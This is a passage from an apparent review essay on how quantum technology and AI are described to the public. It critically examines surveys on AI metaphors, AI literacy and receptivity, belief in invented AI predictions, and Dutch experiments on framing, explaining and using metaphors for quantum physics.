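Teachers of quantum computing see the effects of popular accounts more directly. Meyer, Passante and colleagues (2023) interviewed six university instructors in the summer of 2021 for *How media hype affects our physics teaching*. They never asked about the media, but all six instructors brought up media hype as an important influence on their teaching.

All of the instructors said that popular media were a large part of why students chose the course. The same media gave students wrong ideas. One instructor, called Edwin in the paper, spends a lot of time addressing the belief that a quantum computer can "magically" follow every path at once. He and two others design their courses with media coverage in mind. Another, Carl, hopes that graduates will recognise when someone is trying to sell them "snake oil". Meyer describes a student who had just finished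 introductory mechanics and tried to explain a popular science article to her. She pointed out that the student's reading violated the conservation of energy, and the student left convinced that the laws of mechanics had been disproved.

These instructors' accounts suggest that exciting language can attract people while misinforming them. But the courses were optional, so the instructors met only people whom the coverage had attracted, and Vermaas worries about those it puts off. Other research on quantum education has a similar gap. *Resource Letter QIE-1* (Meyer, Goorney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of studies took place at elite institutions in the United States or Europe.

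### What Americans compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ... because ...". The researchers recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a thousand took part in each of twelve months, and the samples closely matched the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and education. The researchers blocked copying and pasting, and removed 276 answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them.

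Software grouped the 11,790 usable metaphors by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common ones, including "tool", "brain", "thief" and "god". About nine in ten answers fitted one of the 20. The researchers then measured how human each metaphor made AI sound, using a language model to estimate which pronoun best fits the sentence:

score = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

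"He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so the metaphor "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like, while "AI is a library" scores below zero. A similar method measured how warm and how competent the metaphors made AI sound.

Over the period, the measure of human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. Journalists did not necessarily cause these increases. ChatGPT and its rivals improved during these months and many more people tried them, so people may have been describing their own experience. The human-likeness measure also treats hostile images of AI as human if they depict a person, such as a thief.

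The metaphors and their scores predicted about a fifth of the differences in how much people trusted AI, and slightly less of the differences in how willing they were to use it. "God", "brain" and "thief" were among the most useful predictors, and people who described AI as a thief tended to trust it less. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely than others to describe AI in human terms. Older people and people of colour also trusted AI more, but women seem to trust it less than men do.

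The American public is less optimistic about AI than experts are. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of the experts, and 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. Because these questions were about AI's effects, the answers do not show which group better understands its abilities. They suggest, however, that years of hype had not made most Americans optimistic.

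Europeans are also more likely to expect AI to help solve major problems than to trust research that uses it. *Breakthroughs in science & technology largely outweigh challenges, think most Europeans* (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform) describes a European Commission survey of 34,207 people in 35 countries, conducted in September and October 2024. ERA Portal Austria (2025) reports that half of EU citizens agreed that AI used in science will lead to solutions to major challenges such as climate change, but only 38% said they trusted research done with its help.

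### Who wants to use AI

In 2025 Tully, Longoni and Appel reported, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it, though most people assume the opposite. By AI literacy they mean what a person knows about AI, as measured by a test, and by AI receptivity they mean willingness to use AI or have it do a task.

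The researchers first collected predictions from 63 users of X, 30 users of LinkedIn, 38 business students and 301 people on Prolific. In each group, between 64% and 74% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and at most 19% predicted the reverse. They also asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose those with higher AI literacy.

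Tully and colleagues then compared 27 countries. They measured literacy with an index of AI "talent", which combines indicators such as AI-related job titles, programming activity and course enrolments. They measured receptivity with an Ipsos survey from late 2021, which asked people whether they agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. Agreement was lower in countries with higher talent scores, by about six percentage points for each doubling of the score. The link was weaker but remained after the researchers allowed for income, schooling and life expectancy.

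This comparison is weak evidence about individuals, because the index mostly describes specialists and is a poor measure of what ordinary people in a country know. One of the four statements was a forecast that AI would profoundly change the respondent's daily life within three to five years. ChatGPT appeared a year later. More people agreed with this forecast in countries with less AI talent, and it turned out fairly accurate, so it is odd to treat their agreement only as a sign that they knew less.

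Six further studies tested individuals with either 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. The last column below expresses the results as the difference between two people whose scores are one standard deviation apart, roughly an average scorer and a fairly good one.

| Participants | What the researchers measured | Change per extra correct answer | Change per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | How far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | −0.2 |
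| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in six months (1–5) | −0.09 | −0.2 |
| 1,006 Americans, representative sample | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 people on Prolific | Agreement with the four Ipsos statements (1–7) | −0.04 | −0.1 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.2 |
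| 1,006 market research panellists, group judging tasks that need human traits | Preference for AI over a human (1–7) | −0.12 | −0.4 |
| Same panel, group judging tasks that don't | Preference for AI over a human (1–7) | +0.08 | +0.2 |

The differences are small, mostly 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five- or seven-point scale. In the study of online workers, AI literacy alone accounted for about 7% of the variation in past use. The link remained when the researchers controlled for general knowledge, gender, desire for independence and readiness to adopt new technology. People who scored higher on the AI test were in fact more ready to adopt technology in general.

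The final study used ten pairs of tasks, with both tasks in each pair drawn from the same field. In news, for example, the pair was writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts and sources. People with lower scores were more willing to hand over tasks like writing the editorial, while people with higher scores were more willing to hand over tasks like fact-checking.

### How magic comes into it

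To explain these results, Tully and colleagues compare two imaginary people who hear that AI can predict how funny a joke is. The one who knows little about AI assumes that this takes a sense of humour. A machine with a sense of humour seems magical, and the awe this inspires makes the person keen to use it. The one who knows that software can find patterns in old jokes and their ratings is less amazed and less keen. If this is right, the difference should be smaller for tasks like checking facts, which people don't generally think require a personality, and the studies of tasks found that it was smaller or reversed.

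The researchers also measured the steps in between. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and whether thinking about AI gave them feelings of awe. They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things passes through others:

1. They estimated how much lower people rate AI as magical for each extra correct answer. In the Prolific study the drop was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.
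2. They estimated how much more awe people report when they see AI as more magical, comparing people with the same test score.
3. They estimated how much more receptive people are when they feel more awe, comparing people with the same test score and the same view of AI as magical.
4. They multiplied the three estimates to get the part of the link that runs through magic and awe, and recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples of the data to see how far it might vary.

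In the Prolific study, the path through magic and awe was between −0.05 and −0.02 per correct answer. The whole link was −0.04, so magic and awe could account for nearly all of it. In the representative American sample, the researchers measured magic but not awe. The path through magic was between −0.03 and −0.01 of a total of −0.10, so seeing AI as magical explained at most about a third of the link.

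People with lower scores were more willing to use AI even though, in the Prolific study, they rated it less capable than high scorers did across seven tasks ranging from recommending music to piloting a plane. They were also more afraid of its effect on humanity, and a follow-up study found that they saw its use as less ethical. When the researchers held views of capability and fear constant, the link between low literacy and willingness became stronger.

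Finding AI magical is therefore different from overrating it, although critics of enchantment tend to treat the two together. A conjuring trick amazes people because they thought it was impossible, and people who expect less of computers are easier to amaze. Critics may still be right to worry about reliance, since people who find AI magical are readier to hand tasks to it even though they consider it less able. But a talk that corrects exaggerated claims about AI would not address this willingness, because it doesn't come from exaggerated beliefs about what AI can do.

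Mediation analysis cannot establish the order of events. The researchers asked about magic, awe and willingness in the same sitting, and people who already like AI may be more likely to agree with statements such as "I feel that I am witness to something grand". Random assignment would give better evidence of the order, and experiments that vary how a text describes AI partly do this.

Careless answers are another possible explanation. People who click at random score badly on the test and give ratings near the middle of every scale. They will therefore look keener on AI than attentive people do for creative tasks, if attentive people mostly prefer a human for those, and less keen for routine tasks, if attentive people mostly prefer AI. This could produce even the reversal in the final study. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, including three in the study of 26 tasks, and random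 clicking cannot explain the pattern across countries. Their data are public, so other researchers could check whether the link holds without the lowest scorers.

### Who gains from the magic

Tully and colleagues warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, and suggest that firms selling to people with low AI literacy could benefit from promoting "an aura of magic". They add that they are not calling on firms to exploit these people, and that companies should design products with customers' welfare in mind.

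This advice treats willingness to use AI as the goal. That makes sense in a marketing journal, because a company loses a sale when a customer stops being amazed, but the customer may lose nothing. A student who learns how chatbots work and then decides to write an essay without one has arguably benefited.

Knowledge also seemed to shift people's willingness to use AI as much as reduce it, since high scorers were more willing than others to let AI check facts. If education had the same effect, people might use AI less for editorials and more for verification, which many journalists would welcome. But users could still be worse off if AI became less appealing to them. Respondents who knew less about AI underrated it compared with those who knew more, and awe may have led some of them to try tools that turned out to be useful.

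In these studies, however, Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew about AI instead of teaching them about it, because it is difficult to change people's knowledge in a short experiment. People who score well on an AI test differ from others in many ways, so it is uncertain whether a course, or a TEDx talk that explains the technology, would make its audience less willing to use AI.

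### Believing an invented prediction

Researchers have tested whether people will believe an AI system's predictions about them, which is a more worrying kind of willingness. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 participants made-up assessments of their personality and star sign, then had them play a simulated investment game. Each participant then received invented predictions about their future investing behaviour, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants, chosen at random, received positive predictions and the other half negative ones.

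The researchers conclude that people generally found the invented AI predictions convincing, but this depended on whether the predictions were positive. In their model, a woman with a bachelor's degree, the reference case, would rate the validity of a positive AI prediction at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower, or about 3.9, just under the neutral midpoint. The source made less difference. People rated the astrological version 0.66 points below the AI one, and the version based on personality psychology about the same as the AI one.

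People who believed one source tended to believe the others. Belief in the AI prediction was also stronger among people with more paranormal beliefs, more positive attitudes to AI or more interest in investing, and weaker among more conscientious people. People who scored one standard deviation higher on paranormal beliefs rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. The researchers had expected analytic thinkers to find AI more credible than astrology, but they found no clear effect of thinking style.

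Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition". The label fits only in part. Each participant rated all three predictions, and some people rate everything generously, which would produce a correlation between ratings of AI and astrology even if nobody was superstitious about AI. Participants had also just played an investment game, so they had some reason to think a computer could have learned from their choices. The astrological predictions had no such data behind them, and participants did trust them less.

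The experiment gives more reason to worry about flattery than about magic. A company that wanted people to accept an AI system's judgement of them would gain more by making the judgement pleasant than by choosing whether to attribute it to AI or astrology.

### The media and people's own experience

None of these surveys can show that media coverage caused a belief. Participants in the 2017 British workshops said their sources included television documentaries, science fiction and *The Big Bang Theory*, and some said they had paid little attention to the details in news reports. But people who already find physics exciting tend to watch more documentaries, so a survey that links documentaries to excitement cannot show which came first. Interviewing the same people several times, before and after a burst of coverage, would help.

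People who use AI every day can also judge it from their own experience. Someone whose chatbot drafts good letters but gets a train time wrong has reason to trust it with letters and check the timetable, whatever a speaker says about magic. But using a system shows people what it does, not how it works, and in the study of online workers the heaviest users scored lower on the AI test. Their experience can also go out of date quickly, since a person who gave up on a weak chatbot in 2023 may still judge AI by it. They also can't learn from it how a company treats the workers who label its data. Everyday use may reinforce some of the language critics dislike, because a program that holds a conversation is easy to compare to a person.

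Almost nobody has such experience of quantum computers. In the British workshops of July 2024, participants who had just heard a basic explanation drew machines ranging from supercomputers to phone-sized devices, and one woman had assumed that a quantum computer would fit on the head of a pin. The 45 participants often drew on what they knew of other technologies. Many raised the loss of jobs to AI before they were shown any information about it, and some feared that quantum computers could become "uncontrollable", especially in combination with AI. A woman from Wales asked whether computers were going to "supersede us". What people hear about AI, and what it does for them, may therefore already be shaping their views of quantum computers.

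## Experiments on describing quantum technology

To test whether wording itself changes what people think, researchers have to randomly assign people to read different texts. Meinsma's dissertation reports two such experiments on quantum technology, both run by researchers at Leiden University. The first, in May 2023, tested whether calling the science enigmatic puts people off, as Vermaas expects, and whether it matters if a text explains the physics or mentions benefits and risks. The second, in early 2025, tested whether explanations help readers of a news story, and whether a metaphor, which Grinbaum recommends, works better than a plain description.

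*Like a coin spinning in the air* (Meinsma, Reijnierse and Cramer, 2026) reports the 2025 experiment and appeared in the journal Metaphor and the Social World. *The effect of frames on engagement with quantum technology* (2024), a preprint, reports the 2023 experiment. The dissertation still listed the preprint as under review in January 2026, and no journal version seems to have followed. Vermaas, whose claim the 2023 experiment tested, is one of the preprint's five authors.

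### Sixteen versions of a short text

For the 2023 experiment, the survey company KiesKompas recruited 649 Dutch adults. The researchers dropped 12 who finished in 90 seconds or less, which left 637. The shortest version of the text was two sentences long and described quantum technology as an emerging technology that uses scientific knowledge describing the smallest particles, such as electrons. The enigmatic version was identical except that this knowledge describes the particles "in a mysterious way" (in Dutch, *op een raadselachtige manier*).

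Half the participants also read an explanation of superposition, entanglement or contextuality. The researchers wrote both a definition and an analogy for each concept so that the result would not depend on a single text. They left out the technical terms because jargon is known to discourage people. In one analogy, a car drives on two motorways, the A2 and the A28, at the same time.

The last part of the text varied too. Some participants read that quantum technology could save or extend lives through new medicines, some read that it could be used for cyber warfare, some read both and some read neither.

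Combining these choices gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 versions, with only about 40 readers each. But to measure the effect of the enigmatic wording, the researchers compared all 316 people who read it with all 321 who didn't, and they used the same 637 people to measure the effect of an explanation. A simpler design, with one control group and a separate group for each change, would have needed more people for the same precision. Apart from benefits and risks, they did not test whether the changes influence each other. For example, the enigmatic wording might do less harm when an explanation follows, but this analysis can't show whether it does.

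### How the researchers measured engagement

After reading, participants rated 16 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers adapted the statements from a scale that Shulman and colleagues had used in 2020 to study jargon. It divides engagement with science into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Example, in short | Statements | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | I plan to look up information about quantum technology soon | 3 | 3–15 |
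| Internal efficacy | I am well qualified to join discussions about it | 4 | 4–20 |
| General interest | I want to learn more about it | 6 | 6–30 |
| Perceived knowledge | I am well informed about it | 3 | 3–15 |

A participant's score on each dimension is the sum of their answers. The sample was 62% male and its average age was 57, so the researchers weighted the answers to match the Dutch population in gender, age and education.

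### The enigmatic wording

The next table shows the score the researchers' model predicts for readers of the two-sentence text, and how much the enigmatic wording changed it. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors Meinsma reports.

| Dimension | Score without the wording | Change with the wording | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 7.62 | −0.41 | −0.90 to 0.08 | 0.101 |
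| Internal efficacy | 8.53 | −0.53 | −1.08 to 0.03 | 0.064 |
| General interest | 17.67 | −0.77 | −1.58 to 0.03 | 0.059 |
| Perceived knowledge | 6.00 | −0.14 | −0.54 to 0.26 | 0.486 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect. Researchers usually accept an effect when p is below 0.05. Running four tests makes a false positive more likely, so the researchers divided 0.05 by four and required p to be below 0.0125. None of the changes came close to that threshold, and the preprint concludes that the enigmatic frame "does not affect engagement".

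That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Failing to detect an effect is evidence that there is none only if the study would probably have detected one. If the wording really lowers interest by the estimated 0.77, an experiment like this, with 637 participants and a threshold of 0.0125, would detect the effect only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 2,000 participants.

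All four changes are also negative. This is weaker evidence of harm than four independent results would be, because the same people answered all the statements, and someone who is bored by quantum technology will tend to score low on several dimensions. When the researchers tested the four dimensions together, the effect of the wording was again not significant (p = 0.167).

The interval for the change in interest runs from −1.58 to 0.03. Interest was measured with six statements, so this is between a quarter of a step down and almost no change on each five-point answer. The data are compatible with no effect or a small harm. A large harm is unlikely, because even the worst end of any of the four intervals is only 0.3 of a step per statement. The word "mysterious" also probably did not raise interest on average, although Tahan hoped that an odd word such as "spookytechnology" would make people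 curious.

Vermaas expects enigmatic talk to make people feel less able to understand the subject, which is a prediction about one dimension in one direction. If the researchers had planned to test only whether the wording lowers internal efficacy, the p-value would have been about 0.03, below the usual threshold. Choosing that test after seeing the results would be unfair, but someone could announce it in advance for a new experiment.

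Even if the effect is real, it explains little of people's lack of confidence. Readers of the plain text averaged 2.1 out of 5 on the internal efficacy statements, and the enigmatic wording would lower this to 2.0. The British workshops also suggest that the wording matters little, since participants arrived believing that quantum technology was for clever people but never called it spooky. A communicator who avoids the word "mysterious" can expect to raise the average by at most 0.1, which would still leave it nearly a full point below neutral.

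The experiment also tested a much milder framing than the one Vermaas and other critics describe, in which a physicist presents quantum theory as an enigma, often adding that even Einstein found it spooky. The experimental text had no speaker and did not mention Einstein. The framing was a single phrase in a sentence about electrons, and Meinsma reports no check on whether participants noticed it. If they did not, the experiment tested very little.

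The result hasn't settled the matter even within the same research community. In August 2026 Löffler and colleagues repeated Vermaas's warning and called the enigmatic frame "counterproductive". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the only experiment on the frame found at most a hint of harm.

### Explaining the physics

Participants who read an explanation scored 1.171 points higher on general interest (p = 0.004), the clearest effect in the experiment. The score must be the sum of six answers on a five-point scale, since it was 17.67 without an explanation. The average answer therefore rose by about a fifth of a point, from 2.94 to 3.14 (95% interval for the increase 0.06 to 0.33), or from just below neutral to just above it. The dissertation mistakenly describes the increase as 1.171 points "on the five point scale", which would be a much larger effect.

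Part of this increase may reflect what participants thought of the text more than what they thought of the technology. One of the six statements says, in the Dutch version, that what the participant has just read gives food for thought. A car on two motorways naturally gives more food for thought than two dry sentences. The total would look much the same if agreement with that statement had risen by a whole step and the answers to the other five had barely changed. Separate results for each statement, which the researchers must have, would show whether this happened.

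These explanations did not lower internal efficacy, as critics who think strangeness repels people would have expected. The estimated effect was slightly positive (+0.31, p = 0.276). Yet all six explanations describe something strange. Four state outright that we never see such a thing in daily life, and the other two describe a coloured ball that affects another ball miles away and a sweater that has changed from green to grey when you look again. Readers therefore responded better to particular strange examples than to being told that the subject was mysterious. One possible reason is that an example gives people something to think about, which the word "mysterious" alone does not. The experiment can't confirm this, because the explanations were also much longer than the four-word phrase.

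Some of the explanations contained errors that physicists often complain about. In the definition of entanglement, participants read that when the state of one particle changes, the state of the other changes immediately. In fact, nothing someone does to one particle produces an observable change at the other. In the sweater analogy, they read that looking at the sweater physically affects it, which may suggest that a person has to be watching. The researchers did not ask what participants had understood, so the experiment shows that explanations can interest people, but not whether they inform them.

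### Benefits, risks and both together

Adding up the published coefficients gives a predicted score for each version of the last part of the text:

| What the reader saw | Information seeking | Internal efficacy | General interest | Perceived knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.62 | 8.53 | 17.67 | 6.00 |
| The risk only | 7.93 | 9.07 | 18.30 | 6.35 |
| The benefit only | 8.32 | 9.59 | 18.59 | 6.68 |
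| Both | 7.78 | 8.74 | 18.08 | 5.98 |

Meinsma reports two significant results. People who read about the new medicines scored 1.06 points higher on internal efficacy than people who read neither sentence (p = 0.011), about a quarter of a step per statement. The "balanced" text, which gave both the benefit and the risk, lowered perceived knowledge (b = −1.040, p = 0.011).

The table doesn't support the second result as she states it. Perceived knowledge was 5.98 with the balanced text and 6.00 with no mention of benefits or risks, so the balanced text made almost no difference. The coefficient of −1.040 is an interaction, which measures how far the combined effect of mentioning the benefit and the risk differs from the sum of their separate effects. Mentioning only the risk raised the score by 0.34, and mentioning only the benefit raised it by 0.67. If those effects had added up, the score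 with the balanced text would have been 7.02, which is 1.04 higher than it was.

Meinsma interprets the coefficient as a drop compared with the one-sided texts. The balanced text did score 0.70 lower than the benefit-only text and 0.37 lower than the risk-only text, but the p-value of 0.011 is not for either comparison. The published standard errors imply p-values of roughly 0.02 and 0.19 for these differences, and neither meets the researchers' own threshold. The data therefore suggest that mentioning both sides doesn't produce the small rise in confidence that a one-sided text may produce. There is no sign that mentioning both sides makes people feel they know less than before.

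The rise in self-rated knowledge isn't obviously a benefit. People who read a sentence about new medicines rated their knowledge slightly higher, although the sentence doesn't explain how a quantum computer works. Meinsma suggests that conflicting information in the balanced text made readers doubt what they knew, and such doubt is justified in readers who know very little about a technology.

Taken literally, her results imply that communicators should explain the physics, stress the benefits and avoid presenting both sides. She still recommends presenting both, citing Roberson and colleagues' argument that society can steer quantum technology towards its benefits and away from its harms only if people think broadly about both. She considers this more important than a small loss of perceived knowledge. Judging by the numbers above, the loss is even smaller than she believes, though a communicator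 who wants listeners to feel capable may still do better with the benefit alone (9.59 against 8.74).

People can also learn about both the benefits and the risks of a technology without turning against it. *Quantum at a Music Festival* (2025) studied an exhibit on quantum science and technology and found that visitors left slightly more positive about the technology and slightly more concerned about it. The paper counts both changes as a success, because the exhibit was meant to raise awareness of the consequences for society. It also cites earlier work in which showing risks along with benefits increased trust in the information. Festival visitors are not a cross-section of the public, but a survey that measured only support would have missed their increased concern.

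Earlier research on framing new technologies mostly measured support. Cobb's 2005 study of nanotechnology is a useful comparison because that technology was also unfamiliar to most people at the time. Meinsma lists it among several experiments in which mentioning benefits increased support for a technology and mentioning risks reduced it. The Leiden results don't contradict Cobb's, because the 2023 survey measured engagement, not support. Someone can like a technology less after reading about cyber warfare and still be just as interested in it. Participants who read the survey's sentence about risks scored slightly higher on all four dimensions, though none of the differences was significant. A later nanotechnology study by Retzbach and Maier (2015) did measure engagement and also found no significant effect of mentioning risks. A text with both sides raised interest slightly, but only among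 people who were open to new or inconsistent information.

### Ten metaphors and 22 experts

Before the 2025 experiment, the researchers had to choose metaphors for superposition and entanglement. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, to write five for each, and emailed a survey to 67 Dutch-speaking researchers in quantum fields. Twenty-two completed it. Twelve rated the metaphors for superposition and ten rated those for entanglement, in both cases for accuracy and validity on a seven-point scale:

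| Superposition | Rating | Entanglement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin spinning in the air | 4.13 | A pair of dice | 5.30 |
| A radio producing a jumble of sounds | 4.04 | Two dancers in perfect synchrony | 3.80 |
| A cat, a vial of poison and a radioactive atom in a box | 3.21 | Telepathic twins | 3.35 |
| An artist dabbing a brush in several colours | 3.04 | Two compass needles that point in opposite directions | 3.15 |
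| A musician composing a piece | 2.25 | Two clocks with synchronised second hands | 2.90 |

Only the dice scored clearly above 4, the middle of the scale. The coin came first, but it was only 0.09 points ahead of the radio, which is practically a tie with twelve raters. Schrödinger's cat, the most famous of the ten, came third. Some experts valued it because everyone knows it, but others called it incorrect or too complicated to get across.

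The experts' comments explain the low ratings. One objection to the coin was that it illustrates chance, not superposition. A spinning coin lands heads or tails at random, but it has no equivalent of a qubit's amplitudes, which can cancel each other out. No operation on a spinning coin will make it land heads every time, whereas a Hadamard gate can make a qubit in the right superposition give the same result every time. A reader who relies on the coin analogy will learn that quantum computers are random, but not why they might be useful.

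The dancer metaphor, like Krister Shalm's "partner dancing", is open to the objection that dancers can rehearse, so nobody is surprised when they move in step. Bell's theorem rules out this ordinary explanation for entangled particles. The experts liked the dice metaphor best, but it has a similar weakness. The news story describes a pair of dice that always show the same result, and nothing in that description stops a reader from supposing that someone rigged both in advance. The surprising part of entanglement appears only when experimenters measure the two particles in different ways and compare the results, which the metaphor leaves out.

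In the journal article, Meinsma and her co-authors defend their choice. They accept that the metaphors are flawed, since no metaphor matches its subject completely. But they think people can probably imagine a coin that is heads and tails at once, and that the image then conveys something true. That may be so, but the image conveys the misleading popular phrase about being two things at once.

Most of the experts would still use a metaphor themselves, rating the likelihood at 5.68 out of 7 on average. One disagreed and emailed the researchers afterwards, calling it "dangerous to use a metaphor for such a profound phenomenon".

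### A news story with and without an explanation

For the main experiment, the researchers wrote a short news story about a real decision by the European Commission to build eight quantum computers. One of them, costing €20 million, will go to the Amsterdam Science Park. In one version of the story these computers use superposition, and in the other they use entanglement. A third of the readers got no further explanation, a third got a plain explanation of 73 to 80 words, and a third got an explanation of about the same length that used the coin or the dice. The panel company PanelClix recruited 1,176 people in January and February 2025. The 1,167 who remained after exclusions closely matched the Dutch population in age, gender and education.

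Meinsma and colleagues measured perceived comprehension with three questions about the whole article, such as how well people felt they understood it. To measure actual comprehension, they asked people to explain superposition or entanglement in their own words and gave up to four points. An explanation of superposition earned one point each for connecting it with quantum physics, saying that something can be A and B at the same time, saying that a measurement has an influence, and adding that only one state is left afterwards. They also asked about feelings towards quantum technology, such as joy and fear, and about beliefs, such as whether it is useful or harmful.

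| Average score | No explanation | Plain explanation | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived comprehension (1–7) | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.29 |
| Actual comprehension (0–4) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Feelings about the technology (1–7) | 4.39 | 4.36 | 4.28 |
| Beliefs about the technology (1–7) | 4.74 | 4.66 | 4.61 |

People who read an explanation knew more about the phenomenon but felt that they understood the article less well. Both differences were statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly on either attitude measure.

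Readers' knowledge increased, but only slightly. Even after a plain explanation, the average reader supplied fewer than one of the four elements. Readers also earned points for repeating the story's account. For entanglement, they got a point for writing that measuring one part influences the other, which is much the same disputed description that the TEDx coders accepted. A high score therefore means that someone remembered the popular version, which is only part of what Vermaas or Grinbaum would call understanding.

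The drop in felt understanding, about 0.3 points out of 7, has more than one possible cause. The stories with an explanation were almost 50% longer than the story without one, and a longer text may seem harder regardless of content. Meinsma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future experiments give the control group an equally long paragraph about something else. Readers in all three groups may also have judged their understanding correctly. Most of the basic story is about money, a location and a date, which anyone can follow, while the longer versions added a paragraph about particles in several states at once, which most of their readers could not explain afterwards.

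In some earlier research, metaphors made people feel that they understood more than they did. Jaeger and Wiley reported in 2015 that students who read about the greenhouse effect were overconfident, and that those whose text included an analogy were even more so. The Dutch readers showed no sign of this illusion, but an important difference is that Meinsma and colleagues, in the Leiden study, replaced the plain explanation with the metaphor to test its effect alone. In the older studies, researchers usually added the metaphor to a plain explanation, so readers got the same idea twice.

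The metaphors did no better than the plain explanation, whose readers scored 0.13 points higher on actual comprehension (p = 0.069 after correction for three comparisons). This result also missed the significance threshold, but here it is reasonable to conclude that metaphors have no advantage, because the estimate and nearly all of the uncertainty around it favour plain wording. Only 13% of the people who read a metaphor used it in their own answer (33 mentioned the coin and 19 the dice). Both metaphors were flawed, though, and a better one might do more.

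### Readers who took superposition for a market position

Meinsma's dissertation, unlike the journal article, reports that 46 (8%) of the people who read about superposition wrote that it has to do with a competitive position, for example in a market. Of those who read about entanglement, 39 (6.6%) described weaving, mixing or melting things together. Meinsma suggests that words physicists treat as purely technical may mean something different to people outside the field.

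The story itself probably encouraged the first mistake. Its introduction says that the new computers should improve Europe's competitive position, in Dutch *concurrentiepositie*, and its last paragraph mentions the competitive position of the Netherlands. To someone who doesn't know the word *superpositie*, it looks like a very strong version of the same thing. These readers worked out a meaning from the context, as good readers do with an unknown word. A physicist proofreading the article would probably not have noticed the problem, since it only arises for readers who don't know the term.

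### Does understanding improve attitudes?

Grinbaum fears that people will distrust quantum technology if they never learn what makes it quantum. Meinsma and colleagues tested a version of this with a mediation analysis, the method Tully and her co-authors used to study AI and magic. The plain explanation lowered people's sense of understanding the article by 0.32 points, and each point of felt understanding went with feelings 0.42 points more positive, giving an indirect effect of −0.13. The explanation also raised actual comprehension by 0.43 points, and each point of comprehension went with feelings 0.34 points more positive, giving an indirect effect of +0.15. But a separate effect of −0.18, which the researchers cannot explain, cancelled out the positive one.

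They conclude that explanations affect attitudes only through how well people feel they understood the article. The analysis can't establish that, because the experiment randomized who read an explanation but not who felt they understood the article, and people who already like technology may feel more confident that they understood. The overall effect of explanations doesn't have this problem. For the plain explanation, it was between −0.17 and 0.09 on the seven-point scale for feelings, so any improvement in attitude was tiny. The estimates for the coin and the dice were slightly more negative.

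This is evidence against the idea that a short explanation makes people like quantum technology more. It is weaker evidence against Grinbaum's more ambitious proposal. He wanted old stories that convey the beauty of the theory, and he expected them to build trust in physicists. The experiment used a paragraph about a coin, which barely raised understanding, and did not measure trust in physicists. The paragraph also says that quantum computers use superposition and may therefore solve some problems faster, without explaining the connection, which is the kind of jump from concept to device that Grinbaum complained about.

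Meinsma and colleagues recommend that journalists skip the explanation if they want readers to feel that they understood the article, and include a plain one if they want readers to know more about the physics. The first aim is hard to defend on its own, since a writer could achieve it by leaving out everything difficult. Skipping the explanation makes more sense for a writer who agrees with de Jong that the public needs to hear what the technology can do, and who would use the space for that.

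### What a few minutes of reading can't show

The median participant in the 2023 experiment finished the whole survey, including the statements, in 3 minutes and 18 seconds. The TEDx transcripts that Meinsma and her co-authors analysed averaged about 2,400 words, enough for a speaker to repeat the word "weird" many times, and people who follow science may hear quantum physics described that way for years. Repetition could strengthen a small effect, or weaken it as people stop noticing a familiar word. Meinsma recommends giving different groups different numbers of repetitions, or following the same people over a longer period.

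A single session can also exaggerate an effect. Participants answered the statements right after reading, while the text was fresh, and were not asked again later. The increase in interest, a fifth of a step, may have disappeared within hours.

The measures are also limited because it takes no effort to agree that you plan to look up information about quantum technology, and people tend to overstate how much information they seek. Meinsma proposes putting a link at the end of the survey and counting how many people click on it. Online panels also exclude people with limited digital skills, who may be among those most likely to feel that the subject is not for them.

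Averages can also hide opposite reactions. If "mysterious" intrigues people who already enjoy science and discourages people who don't, the two effects could largely cancel out, and both Tahan and Vermaas would be partly right. The researchers did not compare such groups, and with about 320 readers of each wording, they would have struggled to detect a difference between the groups.

A closer test of Vermaas's claim would use a recorded talk. The same physicist could record two versions, one that mentions that entanglement troubled even Einstein and repeats a few times how baffling the subject is, and one that leaves this out. About 2,000 people would be randomly assigned to watch one version. The researchers would ask beforehand how interested each person is in science, offer a link to a real public discussion afterwards, and repeat the questions a month later.

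## Experiments on describing AI

Critics worry that words such as "magical", "thinks" or "understands" make people overestimate what an AI system can do. Researchers can test this by giving people different descriptions of the same system and asking what they expect from it.

Experiments so far have varied the style of a description, its information about benefits or dangers, or its claims about ability. A writer describing a program that drafts letters could change the style by writing that it "understands what you mean" instead of "produces text from your notes". The writer could also add that the program may put clerks out of work, or claim that it writes better than most professionals. Critics of human-like wording suspect that this style implies claims about ability without stating them. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that such wording helps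 produce the misperceptions on which hype depends.

### Articles with the human-like words removed

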